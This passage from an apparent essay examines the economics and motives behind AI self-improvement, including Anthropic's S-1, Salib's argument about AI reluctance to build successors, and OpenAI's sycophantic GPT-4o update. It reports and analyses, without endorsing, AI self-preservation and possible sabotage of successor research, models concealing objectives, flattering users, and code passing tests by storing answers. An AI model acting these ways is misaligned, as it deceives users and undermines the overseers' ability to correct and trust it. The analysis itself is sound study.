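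With chips scarce, better software makes each chip more valuable. A developer with a software lead can earn more per chip than its rivals until they catch up. After that, the benefit passes to customers through lower prices or to chip owners through higher rents. Self-improvement is therefore most profitable for a company that can keep its lead or that owns the chips, and least profitable for one that rents its chips and whose software is easy to copy.

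Private data might protect a profit margin for longer. A popular coding agent gives its developer a record of what users ask for and which answers they reject, and rivals cannot download that record. This advantage could shrink if AI systems learn to make their own training material. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help design the simulated tasks that developers use to train later models.

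Customers who have built their work around one system also need time and money to switch to another. PitchBook's analysts credit Anthropic's infrastructure with helping to retain customers that spend more than $1 million a year, though they based their rating on the assumption that it still does. Very capable coding agents could make switching easier by doing the work of moving a customer to another supplier.

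Even now, developers seem to keep only a modest share of the value they create. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments in which researchers asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The implied benefit to consumers substantially exceeded the companies' revenue. This counts against a valuation that treats most of the benefits of advanced AI as future profit.

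It is weaker evidence that a company would refuse to invest. A temporary lead can repay its cost if the market is large enough. A company that doesn't invest cannot count on keeping its current profits, since rivals with better models would take its customers. Developers might all earn more if none of them automated their research, but each might still lose by being the only one that didn't.

### Research or ordinary work?

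The most profitable use of capable AI may lie outside research, as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025). They estimate that research and development accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in American labour productivity since 1988, or roughly a fifth. About half came from capital deepening, which means more and better equipment for workers. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Because other companies capture most of the benefits of a firm's research, Erdil and Barnett expect AI developers to earn more by automating ordinary office work than by automating research.

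Most of these figures describe research across the whole economy, but an AI developer faces a different choice. It needs better models to automate ordinary work, so research supports sales even though the two compete for money. A developer that wanted only to sell office agents might still automate its research if that were the cheapest way to improve them. The point about captured benefits still applies to developers, for the same reason that competition threatens their margins.

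Erdil and Barnett treat AI research as a possible exception because of the software feedback loop, but they think the need for experiments would probably stop the loop. Labour and capital in American manufacturing have an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, which makes them complements. If AI research were similar, they calculate, a software loop would stop before making algorithms ten times as efficient. This estimate relies on an analogy with manufacturing, and they acknowledge that the evidence on the elasticity for AI research is poor. Whitfill and Wu later tried to measure it for AI companies, but their results did not settle the question.

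They also expected AI to take over many routine jobs before it could fully automate research, since research involves long projects, teamwork and often physical work. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, gives reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. Researchers' salaries are high enough to justify expensive AI labour. Failures also matter less in their work, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. Few rules require a human to do the research, and AI companies have both the expertise and the records of past projects to train on.

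The evidence since then favours the reply about the early stages. OpenAI's agents already finish many of the shorter research tasks that staff give them, while people still do plenty of routine office work. AI has not fully automated research, so Erdil and Barnett could still be right about the last stages.

The choice between selling products and pursuing self-improvement is also less stark than either side suggests, because software engineering skill is useful for both. A coding agent that a bank will pay for can write the code for the next training run, so the developer gets a research tool from a product it would have built anyway. The two goals conflict more over abilities such as choosing which training experiment to run, which are very valuable inside an AI laboratory but have few buyers outside it.

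### Fast research, slow revenue

Cunningham and colleagues' model distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce goods and services that people pay for. The core feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI's ability to make AI could therefore improve faster and faster without a matching acceleration in revenue.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks over time. Suppose the feedback on algorithms adds up to 1.2, which is above the threshold of one needed for acceleration. If each 1% rise in efficiency also makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further rises, the total for broad capabilities is 0.9. Research then speeds up while progress on broad capabilities slows down. This could happen because a computer can score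 a faster algorithm immediately, but training an AI to handle a difficult client or run a factory may require data that is slow to collect.

In a narrow acceleration, a developer could report record gains in its laboratory and still depend on outside funding, because its compute bill would be growing faster than its sales. Its investors would profit only if the gains spread beyond the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while pursuing better benchmark scores, discovers how models can learn from very few examples during use. Such a discovery could quickly make AI more useful everywhere. Investors in narrow self-improvement are partly paying for a chance at discoveries like this, which may not come before the money runs out.

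If improvements directly raised broad capabilities, each gain would bring in revenue and reduce the need for new investors. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would mostly favour tasks that computers can check, including software, mathematics and games. Software already has a large market, so a developer could still earn income from a narrow acceleration.

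The evidence on broad capabilities is mixed. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Yet You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Consumers and software developers could account for some of that growth, and businesses may be buying AI before it has changed how they work. Such early spending by businesses depends on expectations, as investors' spending does, and they could cut it if the benefits fail to arrive.

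### Selling the model or keeping it

UberTool planned to keep its best tools to itself. An AI developer has the same option, but its chips are limited, so it must choose whether to use each hour of computing time to answer customers' requests or to run an automated researcher. A company that maximizes profit would move computing time into its own research until another hour there was worth no more than customers would pay for it.

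Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research or keep them for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as which company it was and whether the government intervened.

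The most common reason for keeping a model rather than selling it, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling it would help competitors. Limited compute came up in ten. One former employee of a frontier developer suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that ratio, the company should move chips from customers to research unless customers would pay ten times the cost of the compute. But the ratio would fall as more artificial researchers joined, because the best projects would be done first and the rest would have to compete for chips to run experiments.

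The main argument on the other side, also raised in ten interviews, was financial pressure. A startup founder pointed out that laboratories have to keep raising money and showing investors that revenue is growing. A researcher at a frontier developer added that AI companies know much less about other industries than their customers do, so they could gain more by selling to those customers than by trying to automate the industries themselves.

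The reasoning in these answers is useful, but the answers are weak evidence of how common each view is, because Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 people they invited. Only seven participants worked at frontier developers at the time. All seven were research scientists, who may know little about how their employers set prices or divide up chips.

Company accounts indicate that three AI developers spent more on compute for research and development than on compute for customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on the former and $2.7 billion on the latter in 2025, so about 40% of the total went to customers. That share was about 21% at the Chinese developer MiniMax in the first nine months of the year and about 5% at Z.ai, also Chinese, in the first half. But much of the research produced models for sale, and the figures don't show how much computing time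 went to AI systems working as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what any company spends on that.

Secrecy can also lower a company's valuation. In 2025 the researchers who spoke to Transformer mostly thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of their public ones, because a developer's valuation depends on investors believing it has a technical edge. Tom Davidson of Forethought told the publication that this could change once internal models were doing most of the research, since a company would then gain more by keeping them from rivals.

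A developer can also sell a weaker model and keep the stronger one. Field and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who expected companies to withhold their largest models and distil them into cheaper ones for customers. The cheaper model brings in revenue and gives rivals less to copy, while the company uses the larger one to develop its successor. How much a company could withhold would depend on how much revenue its investors would forgo in the meantime.

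## What moves the companies in practice?

A company can have a good commercial case for self-improving AI and still pursue it for some other reason. Its founders may want the scientific discoveries, or fear what less careful people would do with the technology. They would still talk to investors about returns, because investors want returns. Choices that someone seeking profit would make differently from someone with another aim are better evidence of motive than what founders tell investors.

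### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the form in which a company must describe its business and risks before it first sells shares to the public in the United States. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which Mowshowitz equates with recursive self-improvement (RSI), and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

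Anthropic had used the phrase more cautiously in June. *When AI builds itself* made "Closing the loop" the last stage of a timeline, dated "20XX?". Anthropic wrote only that, at that stage, agents could become capable enough to build and train models themselves, and Claude could continuously improve its own later versions. A company that bases its business plan on the same stage is doing much more than predicting it.

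Quotations from the filing in other sources support part of Mowshowitz's reading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) puts the share of code at more than 90%, up from the 80% that Anthropic gave for May. The institute is a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Its chair, Max Tegmark, writes that Anthropic boasts to prospective investors that RSI is its "competitive advantage". These quotations suggest that Anthropic relies on the loop and sees it as an edge over rivals. They don't show that Anthropic would lose without the loop, so that claim rests on Mowshowitz's reading.

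In the passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic also warns that misaligned models could undermine its research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. The company added to these warnings when it amended the filing on 2 November. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic now said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, Anthropic also admitted that it had previously failed to notice a marked acceleration until after it happened.

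Shareholders can sue a company that conceals a serious risk, so even a company that cared only about its share price would have strong reason to list each one. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. A statement in those pages that the company could lose to rivals if its research fails would be quite ordinary, and would reveal much less than the same statement in a description of strategy.

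Even a clearly stated plan would not explain why Anthropic adopted it. Tegmark says AI companies are endangering everyone "to enrich themselves". In support, the Future of Life Institute cites a leaked 2023 presentation in which Anthropic pitched investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". That same year, Anthropic publicly warned that using advanced AI in AI research could make catastrophic risks arrive sooner.

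The presentation shows that Anthropic was pitching self-improving AI to investors long before it could do much self-improvement. But the pitch is poor evidence of greed, because a founder who wanted only to keep a careful company at the frontier would probably have made it too. If a profit-seeker would make this pitch 95% of the time and a safety-minded founder 90% of the time, hearing it raises the odds that the founder is a profit-seeker by about 6%.

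The size of the share sale also encouraged ambitious talk. Some buyers surely believed in a race to superintelligence, which gave Anthropic a reason to tell them about the loop, whatever its founders wanted. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, goes further and argues that the offering made sense only to someone who believed Anthropic was about to win that race. That is too strong, because the company was growing so fast that a buyer might simply have expected it to sell much more office software.

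### A target date and companies with nothing to sell

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target describes an ability rather than a product, and OpenAI would be the system's first user. This fits both scientific ambition and a plan to make money from a compounding lead.

Start-ups are more informative because they have no existing sales to protect. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by former Google researchers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, aims to use AI to design better chips, which would then be used to train better AI. In January 2026 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors put in $1 billion that year and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Its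 stated goal is superintelligence rather than self-improvement, but it is the clearest case of a developer choosing to have no products.

If the need for sales were the main reason to automate research, Safe Superintelligence would feel little pressure to do it. If its founders were moved by conviction or curiosity, they would automate as early as they could, and they would have more chips for it because no customers would be using them. The company discloses too little about its work for outsiders to tell which it is doing. Its funding shows that a developer can raise billions of dollars without revenue, but its investors presumably still expect a profit, so it has only postponed commercial pressure.

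Secrecy makes the larger companies hard to judge as well. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as working to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers, and introduces a report that gives outsiders a rare look at how they do it. Many critics see it as hypocritical to both warn and build, but several of the explanations that the companies' defenders offer would also lead a company to do both.

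Anthropic has disclosed that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. In about 90% of cases, Claude did large parts of the work under close direction. Roughly 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering. Anthropic asked other developers to publish the same measures, using a common method, so that the public could follow progress toward recursive self-improvement (RSI).

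A developer worried about loss of control would want these figures to be public. A developer about to sell shares might want that too, because it could use the figures to advertise its progress without revealing how to copy it.

### Building it because someone will

Anthropic believes that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its decision to build it "a calculated bet". The company argues that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, and that if so, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes this explanation from Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave.

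People at the company do seem to expect it soon. In May 2026, co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He described this as a technological trend that would, if anything, speed up.

Even if the technology is coming regardless, the bet makes sense only if a careful developer at the frontier improves the outcome by more than its presence worsens the race. The forecast that the technology is coming is also partly a forecast of what the developers themselves will do. Each can cite the others' progress as proof that it is coming regardless, and Anthropic's own progress now gives its rivals the same argument.

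If this conviction is what moves the company, it should sometimes give up money that a profit-seeker would take. Its dispute with the US Department of War is the best example. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the department later designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic won in a district court in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that the company thinks the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

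Goodwill from customers and staff who admire the refusal may offset some of those losses, but the refusal is still hard to explain as a plan to maximize revenue. However, the dispute was about how people may use finished models, and refusing did not slow Anthropic's development of new ones.

Anthropic's record on regulation is more mixed. It opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic withheld its support from the earlier bill until legislators had removed key provisions. A company can honestly think a safety bill is badly drafted, but a developer convinced that its industry might cause a catastrophe would presumably tolerate more flaws in a law than one protecting its sales.

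The companies' calls to slow down are the hardest evidence to interpret. Fortune (2026) noted in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown and wrote that RSI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* (Waldvogel, 2026) reports that leaders of rival companies quickly backed the idea.

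Siegler (2026), in *What if Anthropic is Right?*, observes that many people had come to see the company's positions as purely self-serving. When Anthropic declined to endorse open models wholeheartedly, for instance, they thought it was protecting itself from cheap competition. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It points out that Anthropic published its essay on RSI, which ends with a call for a verifiable way to pause, in the same week that it confidentially filed to go public. The commentary compares the proposal to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy. It argues that only the leading AI companies could afford verification and compliance, so a pause would help them keep their lead.

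The commentary adds that a company can both worry about a risk and profit from it. That is fair, and it means that support for a general pause cannot reveal which motive is stronger, since a leader driven by fear and one driven by profit would both gain from it. A pause that let weaker rivals catch up would reveal the difference, because a leader driven by profit should refuse it, while one driven by fear should accept it if the extra time made AI safer.

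Anthropic has not offered to slow down alone. Mowshowitz takes the S-1 to mean that the company will let in outside evaluators on its own but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. Someone who thinks a careful leader is better than a careless one could defend that condition. But it also lets the company continue as long as any serious rival does, so in practice the company would move at the same pace whether it acted from conviction or for profit.

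### Scientific ambition and national rivalry

Some researchers are drawn to AI that can do research because of what else it might discover. Anthropic, for instance, writes that AI able to build itself could do enormous good in science and healthcare. People with this ambition would keep improving their systems even after further improvements stopped attracting customers. They would also want to publish their results so that other scientists could build on them.

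The companies keep their best methods secret instead of publishing them as scientists would. Their reason could be commercial or a fear of misuse. Scientific ambition probably explains more about their researchers than about the companies themselves. Researchers who want to work on the world's most capable systems have very few employers to choose from, and those employers decide what to publish.

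National rivalry is another reason to hurry. In its S-1, Anthropic warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to build high-tech surveillance states, and said it was committed to working with free societies to counter this. On this view, a slowdown that bound only American companies would be a mistake even if they all agreed to it, because what matters is which countries lead.

Trump reasoned in much this way in September when he rejected the proposed slowdown, citing competition from China. The heads of the American companies had supported the slowdown, which would be surprising if beating China were their main aim. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms, which is hard to explain by a simple wish for American military strength but is consistent with a wish to keep surveillance out of free societies.

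Rivalry between countries therefore seems to influence the US government more than it influences the developers. It can still affect what developers do, because companies that want to slow down together may need their government's help or at least its permission.

### Would the systems improve themselves anyway?

The oldest explanation for self-improving AI other than profit does not depend on what the companies want. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently capable system with a goal would try to improve itself. Such a system compares actions by how well they serve its goal, and one possible action is changing its own software or hardware. A change that made it better at planning would help with every later decision, so it would be worthwhile whether the goal was to win at chess or to cure a disease. Nobody would need to program the system to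 want to improve.

Omohundro also expected such a system to protect its goal while it improved, because a new version with a different goal would be worse than no new version, judged by the system's current goal.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this condition is so hard to meet that it reverses the conclusion. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act. The argument begins with three common reasons to worry about advanced AI: high ability is compatible with any goal, capable systems tend to seek resources and protect themselves whatever their goals, and alignment, which here means giving a system the goals its maker intends, is difficult. Salib points out that all three would also apply to an AI considering whether to build a more capable one.

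Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more capable successor with a copy of that goal. If each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, they become rivals for the same steel, and the successor is likely to win. The first AI could try to avoid this by giving both systems the goal of raising a shared score.

Training a successor on the same score would not ensure that it shared the first AI's goal, because training can produce a goal that merely accompanied high scores. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting surplus keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, the first paper-clip AI might have learned to value bending metal into clips, while its successor discovers that casting them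 is faster and learns to value that instead. The successor would score higher but abandon the first AI's goal. The first AI could not simply copy its goal into the successor either, because that goal would be spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

Making exact copies would avoid retraining, but if the system's goal were to maximize the metal *it* bends, each copy would be another rival. Running the same system on faster hardware would be safer, though the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing.

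Salib argues that whether an AI system would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor. In three of the six possible orders, it learns to align a successor before it recognizes the risk, so it never has a reason to stop. In the other three it pauses, either before it starts improving itself or partway through. Salib thinks recognizing the risk is the easiest of the abilities and alignment the hardest, so a pause is likely. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems get to decide.

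So far progress has accelerated instead. Claude's share of leadership in Anthropic's research rose from zero to a quarter in six months, and no plateau has appeared. This counts against the prediction, but only weakly against the reasoning behind it. Current models may not have stable goals that a successor could threaten, or may not connect a routine coding task with their own replacement. They also do the work because people assign it, whereas Salib's argument is about what a system would choose for itself.

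A more serious difficulty is that refusing to help build a successor might not protect an AI's goals. If the developer would build one anyway, an AI that helped might at least influence the successor's values. Anthropic was in much the same position when it decided that careful people should build a dangerous technology before others did. Salib expects AI systems to avoid racing one another because they can cooperate more easily than people can. But the systems would also have to stop their owners from racing, and the owners have money at stake and can train a different model.

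Omohundro's drive would be visible if systems began improving themselves without being asked, for example by taking extra computing power or changing their own training against instructions. In the progress reported so far, people still set the direction, and Waldvogel reports Anthropic's statement that Claude never works fully autonomously without a human in the loop. At present, the self-improvement loop runs because companies pay for it.

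If AI systems developed a strong tendency to preserve themselves, this might work against the companies' plans. Anthropic warned investors about self-preserving behaviour and about models that conceal their objectives. By Salib's reasoning, such a model could have reason to sabotage research on its replacement. That would slow the self-improvement loop, but the companies would have lost control of it.

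### What a company wants and what it needs

Founder control helps to distinguish what investors want from what management wants. If outside shareholders were forcing a reluctant company to automate its research, a company whose founders could outvote them should move more slowly. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on most matters, while a trust chooses most of the board. *The Register*, quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), concluded that Wall Street could pay for Anthropic's ambitions without necessarily controlling its decisions. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' financial interests.

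This company nevertheless expects to meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration very soon. Shareholders' votes cannot explain this. The founders might be acting on conviction or pursuing their own wealth, since they also own shares, and their control over the company would look the same either way.

Control does not remove the need for money. Amodei told Fortune in 2025, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", and described this as something he had needed to learn about business (Fortune (2026) repeats the interview). The remark could equally come from someone who loves profit or someone who has discovered how much a research programme costs.

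Anthropic's finances leave it little room to ignore commercial pressure. According to *The Register*'s figures, it made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, although its own adjusted figures show a profit of $1.6 billion. It has also committed to spend far more on computing than it earns. Even founders with no interest in money would have to get the difference from customers or investors, who can choose a rival with better models.

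The need for capital does not determine every decision. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had plenty of other customers, and the refusal left its models as capable as before. Slowing its research while competitors continued would hurt it more, because keeping those customers and raising more money depend on the quality of its next models. A company may therefore be able to restrict who uses its technology on principle but feel unable to slow its work on the next version.

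## How do markets shape what AI systems are built and trained to do?

A developer that feels unable to slow down still has to decide what its next model should be good at, and customers influence that decision through what they buy. The developer must then turn the chosen abilities into scores that training can raise. A model that earns high scores may have tendencies that neither the developer nor its customers wanted.

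### Why research follows money

Directed technical change is the economic theory of how profit draws research towards some technologies rather than others. In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) combines the effects of prices and market size. In its model, a fixed number of scientists choose between two technologies, each suited to a different group of workers.

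When there are two groups of workers, an invention for the larger group sells more copies, which encourages scientists to invent for that group. But the smaller group's products are scarcer and fetch higher prices, which encourages scientists to invent for the smaller group instead. Market size has the stronger effect if the two groups can easily replace each other, meaning that their elasticity of substitution is above one. Scarcity has the stronger effect if it is below one. Programming attracts research for both reasons, since nearly every large business needs software and programmers are expensive.

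The model also includes path dependence, meaning that past progress in a field makes further progress in that field easier. If this effect is strong enough, almost any early lead grows until all the research goes into one technology. Coding looks like a good candidate for strong path dependence, because engineers can use today's coding agent to build the next one. But in the model, a field gains an advantage only if its progress helps that field more than it helps other fields. If coding agents sped up work on AI tutors just as much as work on coding agents, path dependence would not cause tutors to fall behind.

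Profit can also draw research in a direction that is bad for society. In the 2010s, Americans spent more than $30 billion a year on dietary supplements and about $10 billion on antibiotics, although no well-established studies show that the supplements work. Acemoglu gives several reasons why research can go in the wrong direction. Sellers don't pay for the harm they do to third parties, such as the damage from carbon emissions. Too much research goes into products with high profit margins, which in medicine favours late-stage treatment over prevention. Researchers may also chase prestige. Acemoglu thinks the ambition to match human performance has led AI researchers to work too much on replacing workers and too little on helping them.

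The size of the distortion depends on more than the harm itself. Suppose two technologies have equal profit margins and only the second does harm, which cancels a share *h* of its benefit. Society would then want the second technology's level, relative to the first, to equal the market's level multiplied by

(1 − *h*) to the power *e* ÷ (1 − *k* × *e*),

where *e* is the elasticity of substitution and *k* is the strength of path dependence. If the harm cancels a fifth of the benefit, *e* is 1.5 and there is no path dependence, the right level is about 72% of what the market produces. With path dependence of 0.3, it is only about 54%. These inputs are made up, but they show how a modest harm can cause a large misdirection of research when early leads reinforce themselves.

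Governments have often done badly at choosing technologies, and Acemoglu accepts that companies are better at experimenting. He proposes only that governments measure harms and profit margins and correct for them, which they can do without predicting which invention will succeed. He describes the resulting estimates for automation, health care and energy as suggestive.

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues for intervention while taking a more favourable view of markets. In its basic model, competitive firms already choose the technology that produces the most output. A government that could redistribute income freely would choose the same technology and then share the proceeds. But if it can't redistribute income, it may do better to give up some output for a technology that raises the wages of poorer workers. A government that puts more weight on workers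 will want to automate fewer tasks.

Korinek and Stiglitz also find that when workers have bargaining power, firms prefer inventions that make those workers easier to replace, even if production becomes less efficient. They suggest remedies such as lower taxes on labour, taxes and subsidies for particular innovations, and public research to help workers. They also hope to persuade entrepreneurs directly. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* suggests giving developers better guidance on how their design choices affect jobs.

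Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in a later version of *Steering Technological Progress*, add that as technology lowers the value of human labour, this kind of steering at first becomes more useful, but past some point it is better to redistribute income. Any steering still worth doing then aims mostly at people's well-being rather than their productivity.

All of this theory is about which products companies develop. It applies to how models behave only by analogy, with a model's tendency to mislead people treated like a factory's carbon emissions. Policy would be harder for models because a government can measure a factory's emissions, but would have to find a way to measure a tendency to flatter before taxing it.

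### Why coding comes first

Coding is the clearest case of an ability the market favours. The Next Web attributes Anthropic's growth to businesses' demand for Claude's coding abilities and, more recently, to its cybersecurity model, Mythos. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that business users who don't use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, spend less than $75 a month on average. GeekPark (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reads the filing as showing that the top 5% of business users who do use it spend about 20 times as much, which implies up to $1,500 a month.

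This comparison exaggerates the gap between typical users because it sets the heaviest coders against the average of everyone else. It also doesn't prove that coding earns more per chip. An agent that writes a program, runs the tests and fixes the errors uses far more computing time than a short conversation, and most customers pay for what they use. Usage fees made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

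The figures do show that business customers matter most to Anthropic. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Subscriptions supplied the other 20% of revenue, and some of those were also business plans. Anthropic told investors that its established customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, but it left individual subscribers out of that measure. This suggests that its managers watch business spending more closely, but it doesn't establish GeekPark's stronger conclusion that the company hardly cares about individuals.

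Coding is also unusually easy to score, because a computer can run a program and check the result in seconds. The developer can also use the same agent in its own research.

Developers have three good reasons to start with coding, so it is hard to say how much of that choice is due to the market. A laboratory with a rich donor and no customers would probably start there too. The market's influence is easier to see in abilities for which the reasons conflict. New mathematics has few buyers but is easy to check, at least when a computer can read the proof. AI's rapid progress in mathematics shows that developers will pursue an ability without a large market if it is easy to score or brings prestige. By contrast, businesses would pay well for AI that can manage a difficult client, but no program can quickly check whether the client was handled well.

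The market therefore has the most influence where customers want something developers can measure. Customers who want an ability that is hard to measure may have to wait for it, or may get a model that has learned to do something easier.

### How a commercial aim becomes a score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a model trained on large amounts of text into a product. The model first learns to imitate good answers from people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, including ones for whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The scores OpenAI chooses and the weight it gives each one determine what the model learns.

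In coding and mathematics, a program can score a model's answers. Developers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two of them pass all the tests. A passing attempt scores one and a failing attempt scores zero, so the average is 0.25. In one common version of the method, training reinforces the two successes because they are 0.75 above average and discourages the six failures because they are 0.25 below it. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the developer needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

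In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits this method with much of the progress in coding and mathematics since early 2025, but doubts that it will spread to everything self-improvement requires. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to answer the research questions behind unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the experiments, but they kept pursuing approaches that had become obviously fruitless. The experiment tested particular models, and OpenAI's agents more than doubled their success rate on some research tasks during 2026. The difficulty of scoring research is a more lasting obstacle, because developers can't train directly for good research judgement without some way to recognize it.

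Even a checkable score can leave out much of what a customer wants. A program tested on sorting ten lists, for example, could pass by storing the ten correct answers. Tests for correct output also don't reward code that is secure or easy for people to maintain. A developer can add tests for these qualities, and has a commercial reason to if customers notice the difference.

Conversations often have no correct answer to check against, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model to predict those preferences. That model can then score millions of new answers without more human ratings. Developers can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in their products.

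These scores stand in for a commercial aim that takes too long to measure during training. A company may want subscribers to stay for years, but it can't wait years to score an answer. It can see immediately whether a user clicked thumbs-up. The click is useful because people who dislike a model's answers probably won't keep paying for it. But it records how someone felt about one answer, often before they had acted on it.

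### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, such a score led an OpenAI model away from the company's own aims. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

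By Sunday the company understood the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI traced the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users, who sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

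A small calculation with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 1 on the main score and 0.5 from users' clicks, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.8. If the main score counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.64. If it counts for only 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.70. Developers can therefore train a model to flatter people without intending to, by giving too much weight to a signal that is usually helpful.

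OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their clicks, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. These users liked the update, and the company released it based on their response.

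OpenAI used people's approval both to help train the model and to judge the result in the trial, a weakness that would be easy to repeat. If users like flattery, training on their clicks will produce more of it, and a trial based on their clicks will count this as an improvement. A much larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have corrected this error.

The episode is good evidence that a training signal can defeat a company's stated aims, since OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. It is weaker evidence that the profit motive was responsible. A charity that wanted to help its users might also have trained on their clicks, and OpenAI did not say in its account that anyone expected the update to raise revenue. OpenAI also withdrew the popular version once it understood the problem. It promised to test for sycophancy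 and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users responded well.

### Attention, advertising and companionship

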